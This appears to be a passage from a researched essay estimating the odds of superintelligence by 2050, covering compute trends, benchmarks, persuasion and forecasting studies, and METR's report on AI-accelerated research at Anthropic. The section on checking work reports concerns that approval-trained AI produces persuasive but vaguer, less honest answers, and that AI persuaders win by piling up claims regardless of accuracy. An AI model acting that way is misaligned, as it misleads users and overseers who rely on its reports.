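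An agreement between the United States and China is the most likely route to a halt that lasts beyond 2050. Ord wants a moratorium rather than a pause, because a pause ends automatically, whereas someone has to make the case for lifting a moratorium. He says the many people who think neither government could trust the other to comply have given the problem very little thought, and that the Cold War produced solutions nobody would have expected. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their bomber fleets, crews sawed the aircraft in half and left the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. Ord also points to human cloning, which most scientists avoid because they consider it wrong, not because anyone watches every laboratory.

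Plenty of evidence suggests that an agreement won't come soon. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the American companies' appeals for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic". CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that one expert thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties. Cloning is also an imperfect comparison, since nobody was investing a trillion dollars a year in it. Even a successful moratorium might not last. Ord concedes that chips could pile up while many developers wait just below the limit, ready to race when the moratorium lifts. But he thinks a long moratorium could get easier to maintain as people grow used to it and speculative investment dries up.

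Nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate the chance of a halt that lasts beyond 2050. It is possible, though, to see how small the yearly chance must be for a confident forecast to survive it:

| Yearly chance that a lasting halt begins | No halt after 5 years | After 10 years | After 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 79% |
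| 2% | 90% | 82% | 62% |

Even a small yearly risk of a halt in progress adds up. If the risk is 2% a year, the chance that no halt begins is 90% over five years but 62% over 24 years. Anyone who is more than 95% sure of superintelligence by 2050, and who thinks it might take until then, has to put the yearly risk at about 0.2% or lower.

The 24-year figures overstate the effect of a halt for those who expect superintelligence early, because a halt that begins after it arrives comes too late to prevent it. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in each year and a lasting halt has a 2% chance of beginning. Without halts, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2050 would be 92%. With them it is 81%, well above the 57% that comes from multiplying 92% by the 62% chance of no halt in 24 years. Even if the technology were sure to be ready by the end of 2032, the chance of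 getting through those six years without a halt would be 89%. The yearly chance of a halt is also unlikely to stay constant. If alarm grows as AI gets closer to superintelligence, most of the risk of a halt will fall in the last few years before superintelligence would have arrived, and an early arrival date will reduce that risk less than these figures suggest.

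## Which point on the trend would be superintelligence

The calculations so far have counted doublings of AI's time horizon, usually 18 of them, but nobody knows how many would be enough for superintelligence. Premise 2 of the argument for near-certainty is that the causes of recent progress lead to superintelligence. Even a perfectly reliable trend supports that premise only if some point on the trend would be superintelligence.

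### A trend without a finish line

AI has repeatedly gone from failing almost all of a benchmark to solving almost all of it. Ord told 80,000 Hours that this pattern does not show how many more benchmarks are to come. After AI masters one set of abilities, people tend to notice others that the benchmark left out, and there may be one more such set or ten. Similarly, even if METR's trend in time horizons continues exactly, nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AGI.

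Forecasters who built a model on that trend now say much the same. The AI Futures Project's model predicted the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model required an estimate of the time horizon such an AI would have. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this requirement a huge weakness, because it is unclear what time horizon would be enough, or even whether any finite one would be.

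In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained why a finite time horizon might not be enough for superintelligence. Today's AI has a finite time horizon because it fails more than half the time on long enough tasks. But an AI better than the best human at tasks of every length would succeed at nearly all of them, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so on this argument the doublings must eventually come faster and faster. Lifland also thinks that moving from 100-year to 500-year tasks requires far fewer new skills than moving from one-minute to five-minute tasks. He puts the chance of this accelerating growth at about 90%.

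In his model, each doubling requires a fixed fraction of the growth in compute and algorithms that the previous one required. If those inputs grow steadily, the same fraction applies to time. When the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take

d / (1 − r) months

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in spring 2030, when r = 0.9, and after 400 months, in 2060, when r = 0.99. The second doubling would take 3.6 months in the first case and 3.96 in the second. That is a difference of 11 days, and no measurement of time horizons is nearly that precise. Lifland sets r partly by judging how much harder each length of task is than the last, and he gives some weight to fitting past data. He told AXRP that the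 shape of this curve and the level needed for an automated coder are the two big limitations of forecasting from time horizons.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, pointed out that time horizons can understate an AI's ability relative to people, because METR bases its task lengths on only the people who succeed. If only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that person takes an hour, an AI that succeeds 30% of the time gets a time horizon of less than an hour, even though it would beat nearly everyone. METR has few tasks like this, but they would be common in any test of whether AI was better than the best people.

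Lifland and colleagues now prefer to measure coding uplift, which has a clearer endpoint. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at AI companies, and they assume that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Their full model sets the endpoint at 32 instead of 20, which would add less than four months.

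The starting point matters more. A METR study measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The formula puts an automated coder in spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04 and in autumn 2027 if it starts from 4. Either date would leave about two decades before 2050, but getting from an automated coder to general superiority would take further steps. Even for this lower milestone, and assuming that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, Lifland's 90th percentile in August was October 2070 and Halstead's was January 2050. Their central forecasts have become earlier since then.

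Faster progress does not remove the doubt about whether any point on today's trends would be superintelligence. If a forecaster gives a 15% chance that none would be, extrapolating the trends can support a forecast of at most 85%, however steep they become. Any probability above that has to come from other routes to superintelligence.

### Where training can check the answer

Whether the trend leads to superintelligence depends partly on how companies train AI. The recent large gains in mathematics and coding came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The AI attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the answer with a known one or by running the code against tests. Training then makes the AI more likely to do whatever it did in the successful attempts. An AI that solves a problem 2% of the time will succeed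 about 20 times in 1,000 attempts, and it can learn from those successes. As this cycle repeats, the AI starts to solve problems that it previously failed every time, and can learn from those too.

Management decisions can't be checked this way. If a manager reorganises a department, the results appear months or years later and also depend on the economy and luck. Nobody can go back and try a different plan on the same department. Taste in research, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, is also hard to check, because good and bad ideas can look equally promising for years. Long projects make the problem worse, since only four five-year projects could be run one after another before the end of 2050. A company could run many at once, but each would use up real staff and money, like the 100,000 unprofitable cafés in Ord's example.

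Companies can replace the missing check with someone's opinion of how good the work looks. Ord worries that this produces AI that writes persuasive essays instead of telling users the greatest weaknesses of its argument. He suspects that as models get better at avoiding mistakes people can detect, their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to refute instead of more accurate.

There is some evidence that people's approval is a poor check on an AI's work. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for political positions and fact-checked what they said. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. If these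 listeners had been grading an AI during training, they would have rewarded false claims about as readily as true ones. Experts hired to grade an AI's work should do better, but their judgment is least reliable on work beyond what the best of them can do, and superintelligence would have to produce such work.

AI might still learn such skills despite these difficulties. People learn management without failing 100,000 times, so it is possible to learn it from far fewer attempts. Skills that AI picks up on checkable tasks, such as noticing its own mistakes or abandoning a plan that isn't working, may carry over to tasks that can't be checked. Amodei's case for premise 2 relies on such transfer. Ord replies that there is little theory of how AI would become superhuman at skills that nobody can verify, and that this explains why AI's abilities are so uneven.

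### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months earlier, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

AI has also solved problems that no person had solved. One was Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI disproved it by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related, and Ord considers the result impressive. In November, an Anthropic mathematician posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they had found while working with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how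 the prime numbers are distributed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that the proof extends to a more general version of it.

These results refute the idea that language models can only recombine what people already know. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, used to doubt that they could produce insights close to the frontier of human knowledge, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he writes that this is "clearly no longer the case" now that they can solve important open problems. Anyone who gives superintelligence by 2050 a 2% chance because they think machines cannot produce anything new therefore needs another reason for that estimate.

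The results are weaker evidence that AI is far above the best people, even in mathematics. *The Wire* adds that a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis made without AI was announced on the same day, so people could reach that result too. The AI results also come from a field where work is unusually easy to check, because a proof is either valid or not and software can often verify it line by line. They show how far AI can go when it has a reliable check, but they offer no direct evidence about tasks that lack one.

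Ord argues that proving statements is only one layer of mathematics. There are infinitely many true statements, so mathematicians have to choose which are interesting, and the greatest mathematicians invent concepts that make new questions possible. Before Claude Shannon created information theory, nobody could ask how much information a noisy channel can carry. In July, Ord said that AI had not shown it could invent such concepts. He also noted that mathematicians used to spend about half their time on numerical calculation. Calculators took over that work, and software later took over most of the algebra, but mathematics continued.

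Several months have passed since then, but the famous results don't settle the matter, because people had posed the problems. Ord accepts that AI may also learn to choose questions and build theories, so his history is not a reason to expect human work always to move to a higher layer. Earlier tools could do only what they were designed for, whereas the same language models now write proofs, code and political arguments, so one model may master several of the remaining layers at once.

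Results outside mathematics are mixed. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Even partial success supports the view that these systems are more than narrow tools, but the model still failed often, in a simulation that can check success automatically. Superintelligence doesn't require physical skill, so the test matters mainly as evidence of breadth.

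AI does worse on tasks where someone has to judge the quality of the work, and these tasks bear most directly on the question. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and none of the six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Both tests are small, and developers may fix many of the faults, but the results show that AI can solve famous problems in mathematics without yet being able to do a competent week's work in an office.

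### Intelligence without experience

An AI could also be far more intelligent than anyone and still be unable to do many jobs well. Ord compares it to an exceptionally bright student who has just left university. The student might be the most promising applicant in journalism, business or politics, but would still be applying for an entry-level job. The student would be a poor choice for chief executive of Apple, because that job requires knowledge of the company's culture, the trust of colleagues, and experience of a turn in the business cycle.

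Some of this experience takes calendar time to gain. If 10,000 copies of an AI worked in 10,000 companies for a year and pooled what they learned, they would have 10,000 years of work experience, but it would cover only one year of events and include nothing about a recession that hadn't happened yet. Ord guesses that a superintelligent newcomer would need at least six months to perform at a senior level, and in some jobs as much as 20 years. Simulations, better data from workplaces and an ability to learn from fewer examples could shorten this delay.

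The delay between raw intelligence and actual performance affects a 2050 forecast only if superintelligence is defined by performance. Ord uses the word for a system like a brilliant graduate, which has the raw intelligence but can't yet do what senior people do. If superintelligence has to be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, that system doesn't qualify until it can do senior people's work too. For it to qualify by the end of 2050, the raw intelligence would have to arrive by the end of 2030 if the delay is 20 years, or by the middle of 2050 if the delay is six months.

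The longer delay probably applies to only a minority of cognitive tasks. Much of what a chief executive has lived through is on record somewhere, and an AI can read far more case histories than any executive. The AI Futures Project's jobs test exempts 5% of remote jobs, so AI could pass it while still failing at a few jobs that take a decade to learn. The delay matters little if raw superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, but it matters much more if compute growth slows early and AI completes its eighteenth doubling only in the late 2040s.

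### Tasks where nobody can do much better

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. One reason they find the concept incoherent is that people may already be close to the best possible performance on many tasks. People are far from the limit at chess, where a computer can examine vastly more positions, but Narayanan says in slides based on the essay that most tasks aren't like chess.

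The reason they give is "irreducible error", meaning error that no forecaster or planner can avoid because the outcome is partly random. The Brier score shows how this works. If an event has a probability p given everything anyone could know in advance, a forecaster who states q has an expected score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term. When p is 80%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.160 on average. A good human forecaster who says 75% scores 0.1625, so even a superintelligence could improve on that score by less than 2%.

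This argument assumes that the human already has nearly all the relevant information. Suppose more research would split the same events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance of happening and the other with a 65% chance. The best possible average score would then fall from 0.160 to about 0.138. Events that look like chance after an hour of research may be partly predictable to someone who can read everything. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company called Preseen, thinks this capacity for research is AI's main advantage. He reports that AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

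Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable claim, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They expect this to hold particularly when the people work in teams, and above all when they have simple automated tools to help them. A critical essay on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, calls these predictions falsified or soon to be, but the results of 2026 don't quite support that.

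The best evidence on forecasting comes from Metaculus tournaments, because everyone answers the questions before the outcomes are known. Studies that test AI on old questions are less reliable because the answers can leak into what the AI reads, as *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

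| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On this evidence, AI has caught up with trained teams but not outperformed them, so the prediction still stands. People did slightly better in the individual rankings. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the previous season.

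Other comparisons give a similar but less certain answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone, whereas they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is relevant here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams.

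For some questions, ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market. According to *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), nobody had clearly beaten those prices by August. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, AI and human, 442 scored worse than the price. We would expect this result if the best possible forecasts were not much better than the best current ones, but also if existing systems mostly copied the market and better ones had yet to arrive.

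Astral Codex Ten calls forecasting "a great test case" because AI has just reached the level of the best human forecasters, so the bots' scores should now either flatten or keep rising. The change between spring and summer was too small to show which is happening. Astral Codex Ten expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. If AI goes well past the best human teams, one of the two examples chosen to support ceilings near human performance will no longer hold.

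AI has clearly beaten expert humans at persuasion, but on a different task from the one in the prediction. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people rated a British policy proposal, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, had researched the issues in advance and could win £1,000. After about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, the gap was still 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers did.

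The prediction as worded remains untested, because changing your mind about a policy isn't acting against your own self-interest, and giving a few pence to Save the Children isn't really either. A proper test would be something like persuading people to hand over their savings, which researchers could hardly do ethically. AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

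The evidence counts more against the reasoning behind it, because the debaters were evidently not near the limit of what a text conversation can do. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI won by making about three times as many factual claims, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. At human length and speed, people may already be close to the best possible, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But typing speed is as much a human limitation as the number of chess positions someone can examine. The AI systems were also general-purpose models following a written strategy, which suggests that AI can become better than experts at something without being trained specifically for it.

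Because performance on some tasks has a ceiling, a forecaster has to decide what counts as "much better" than humans. Perfect play at noughts and crosses leads to a draw, so no intelligence could play it much better than a careful child, and nobody would count that against a superintelligence. But if many important tasks had similar limits, an AI could match the best people on those, surpass them on everything else and still fail a strict test of being much better at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such an AI might also do each task in minutes and for almost nothing. Astral Codex Ten's author paid $8 for an AI forecast that cited 212 sources and took five minutes, and a human superforecaster gave nearly the same answer. A forecaster who counts speed and cost as part of being "much better" will expect superintelligence sooner than one who counts only the quality of the answer.

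Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim enough to justify confidently denying that superintelligence will arrive by 2050. They describe what they regard as the median outcome, say they cannot be certain of it, and have not put probabilities on it. Someone could accept their whole account as the most likely future and still give superintelligence by 2050 a substantial chance.

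## AI that speeds up AI research

AI does a growing share of the work of building new AI. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Claude led more than 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If AI takes over the rest, each improvement in AI will help produce the next, and trends recorded while people did the research may be a poor guide to later progress. An intelligence explosion is this feedback loop accelerating. Disagreement about this idea explains most of the gap between people who expect superintelligence within three years and those who expect it within thirty.

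### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Suppose a company has a fixed supply of chips and AI does all its research. If the software becomes twice as good, the company gets twice as much research done each month. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of quality takes more research than the last. The balance depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles once. (For time horizons, r stood for something else, a ratio of doubling times.)

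Each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and AI gets through that research twice as fast. Compared with the previous doubling, each one therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long. If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. The loop speeds up only if r is above 1.

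| Doubling of software quality | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 14.3 |
| 3rd | 6.0 | 12 | 17.0 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 12 | 20.2 |
| 5th | 3.0 | 12 | 24.0 |
| First ten together | 40 | 120 | 295 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. They take a little over three years if r is 2 and almost 25 years if r is 0.8. When r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing unless the company adds more chips.

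The AI Futures Project has built models of both kinds. In the one behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 2. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced it with a model that is less optimistic, mainly about how quickly AI's research taste improves. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if nothing but research taste improves, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the old model. (These are doublings of how much AI speeds up research, which is close enough to software quality for a rough comparison.)

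Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to go once round the loop also shrinks rapidly towards zero. With r at 2, the tenth doubling would take 16 days and the twentieth about 12 hours, but companies need weeks or months to train a large model. Ord finds growth of this kind harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth could still be faster than exponential. The difference hardly matters for 2050, because a one-month minimum for each doubling would add only about three weeks to the total time for the first ten.

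### Reasons the loop might fade

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) cites bottlenecks, physical limits and the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but Thorstad's best-known objection is that good ideas get harder to find. For example, keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it did in the early 1970s.

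Even in that example, the loop would not have faded if chips had designed their own successors. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, so r would have been roughly 5. Ideas can therefore get steadily harder to find while r stays well above 1. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether AI software is similar because, as Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) points out, those companies hold most of the data that would settle it.

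Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has tended to bring only linear gains in what computers can do. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Computers' chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds.

Experiments are a more serious obstacle. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a fixed supply of chips can run only so many tests. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling AI labour then multiplies research effort by only 1.41, and the loop speeds up only if r is above 2. Better software partly offsets this by reducing the compute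 each experiment needs. But some ideas show their benefits only at large scale. Forethought gives the transformer as an example, and a million AI researchers with very little compute for experiments might never notice such an idea.

Narayanan doubts that automating tasks leads to faster progress. Many software companies have had AI write nearly all their code over the past year, yet they release products only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that their users are better off. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work that is too hard to specify, which would slow the whole process. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and AI could worsen that slowdown if everyone gets their ideas from similar models.

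Patel answers that AI research is unusually easy to check. Companies care whether a change makes training more efficient, not whether it deepens anyone's understanding, and a computer can measure the result. In early training, the measure is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study of language models since 2019 in which better data explained more of the progress in this early stage than better designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering and artificial text, which AI researchers can produce without knowing much about any other field. A critic, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work in building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. The study doesn't resolve Wu's objection, because it covers the stage with the clearest measure and not the later stages, where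 companies train AI for work that is hard to grade.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time workers, worked at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's AI.

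The headline estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures AI capability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the noise around one way of analysing the data, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. This may be because the index scored Anthropic's older models too low, in which case the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The shape of the curve is also debatable. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user replotted the points and found that a large one-time jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits them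 quite well.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

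Anthropic did not let METR publish estimates of algorithmic progress or details of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The company also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

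Still, the redactions don't seem to hide a slower pace. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had passed that level, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of overall progress, whether observed or expected. Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed it. In a securities filing the same week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

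### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

If AI has nearly doubled overall progress, Cotra estimates that it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Training compute grew no faster than usual, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before. If compute for experiments also grew at its usual rate, the rest of the speedup must come from more labour, and under the square-root rule that means four to nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about tenfold. Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

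In October, Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, a 12-fold speed-up, by clicking emoji in informal polls on the company's chat system. METR treats the results as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had objected to the size and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely accepted METR's findings but later found these multiples implausible. If AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, to giving up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of compute. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall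 progress only 10–12% faster. But OpenAI asked them to compare today's best AI with GPT-5.2, so the answers exclude any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher for Anthropic, but far below seven.

Tadepalli suspects that extra compute for experiments contributed to the acceleration, a possibility METR did not rule out. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. If compute doubled in this way and the two effects multiply, AI would have to account for a factor of only about 1.4 instead of 1.7. Tadepalli adds that a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive ought to give them more compute, so some increase is very likely. AI would be partly responsible for that increase. But a company can't keep shifting compute from other uses into experiments,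 so this part of the gain would not continue for long.

Google DeepMind's recent progress gives Tadepalli another reason for doubt. DeepMind seemed to have fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and its research automation looks less advanced than Anthropic's. If using AI for research were now decisive, the gap should have widened, but DeepMind's newest public models have nearly caught up. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody outside the companies can compare their unreleased models.

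Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what the acceleration implies for the feedback loop. The loop requires more capable AI to produce more research labour, that labour to produce more useful research, and that research to produce more capable AI. Anyone who doubts that AI labour explains the acceleration should conclude that a given amount of research yields more progress than people thought. Either explanation makes an intelligence explosion more likely. Davidson calls this a moderate update, and thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still stop the loop later. If Tadepalli is right that the extra progress came from experimental compute, even a moderate update is too large, because AI cannot multiply compute by itself.

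### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

The AI Futures Project largely accepted METR's estimates. The 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which had been very unlikely under the group's own models, put the world five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for the SAR to 2027 and estimated a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

They reached the date for the SAR in several ways:

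| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-ups that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation of Anthropic's research keeps rising as it has | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the capabilities index keeps adding more speed-up than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

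The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic, some of it self-reported, and a mistake about Anthropic would shift them together. The earliest date comes from running Lifland and colleagues' model many times with different assumptions and keeping only the runs that matched METR's report. Few runs did, and those had the most extreme assumptions. If something the model leaves out caused the speed-up, those runs are a poor guide to 2027. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later. They have not settled why their model was wrong.

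Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, but without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### From AI research to everything else

A SAR would still not be a superintelligence. Tadepalli's first objection is that METR studied only how far AI has automated AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt a later step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, because AI may need data from other fields that research inside an AI company can't supply. METR's report contains no evidence about that step, so it gives no reason for someone who thought in October that AI would plateau before becoming generally superhuman to change their mind.

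GPT-6 is still narrow, since it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit Patel's videos, yet it does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did. Patel thinks that if automated research made that much progress in a single year, the resulting AI would be broadly capable. Learning methods do tend to transfer. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation, then found that it could also generate images. But between GPT-3 and GPT-6, companies also collected enormous amounts of new data and user feedback, and some of that takes time however clever the researchers are. Patel recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

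Ord was more doubtful in July, four months before METR's report. According to the summary of his interview on 80,000 Hours, Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't ignite an intelligence explosion and "might not even work", though he still finds an explosion credible.

By late November, two well-known forecasters disagreed mainly about the software-only singularity, in which AI-driven AI research accelerates without more chips. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed whether AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil put it at 10–20%. Erdil attributed most of this gap to their views on the software-only singularity, and thought the evidence too thin to give it a high probability. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies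 would fully automate their research in 2027, and expected today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

They agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so someone can think the loop will probably fade and still expect AI to do all human work before 2050.

### How the loop changes a forecast for 2050

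In the AI Futures Project's simulations, r ranges from well below 1 to above 2. The next table shows how r affects the date if the loop starts today and the first doubling would take 12 months on fixed compute. The last two columns assume that research effort grows in proportion to both compute and software quality, and that compute grows by 34% a year, the slow pace expected if spending on AI grew only as fast as the economy.

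| r | Ten doublings, fixed compute | Ten doublings, growing compute | Thirty doublings, growing compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 1.2 | 2033 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 1 | 2036 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 0.8 | 2051 | 2034 | 2046 |
| 0.7 | 2080 | 2036 | 2056 |

AI does not yet do all the research, so only the differences between the dates are very informative. Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.8 delays superintelligence by 18 years if compute is fixed. With growing compute, the delay is four years if superintelligence is ten doublings away and 15 years if it is thirty. Nobody knows r to within 0.4, or how many doublings are needed. Errors in r also matter more in one direction than the other. In the last column, raising r from 1 to 2 brings the date forward by five years, while lowering it from 1 to 0.7 delays the date by 22.

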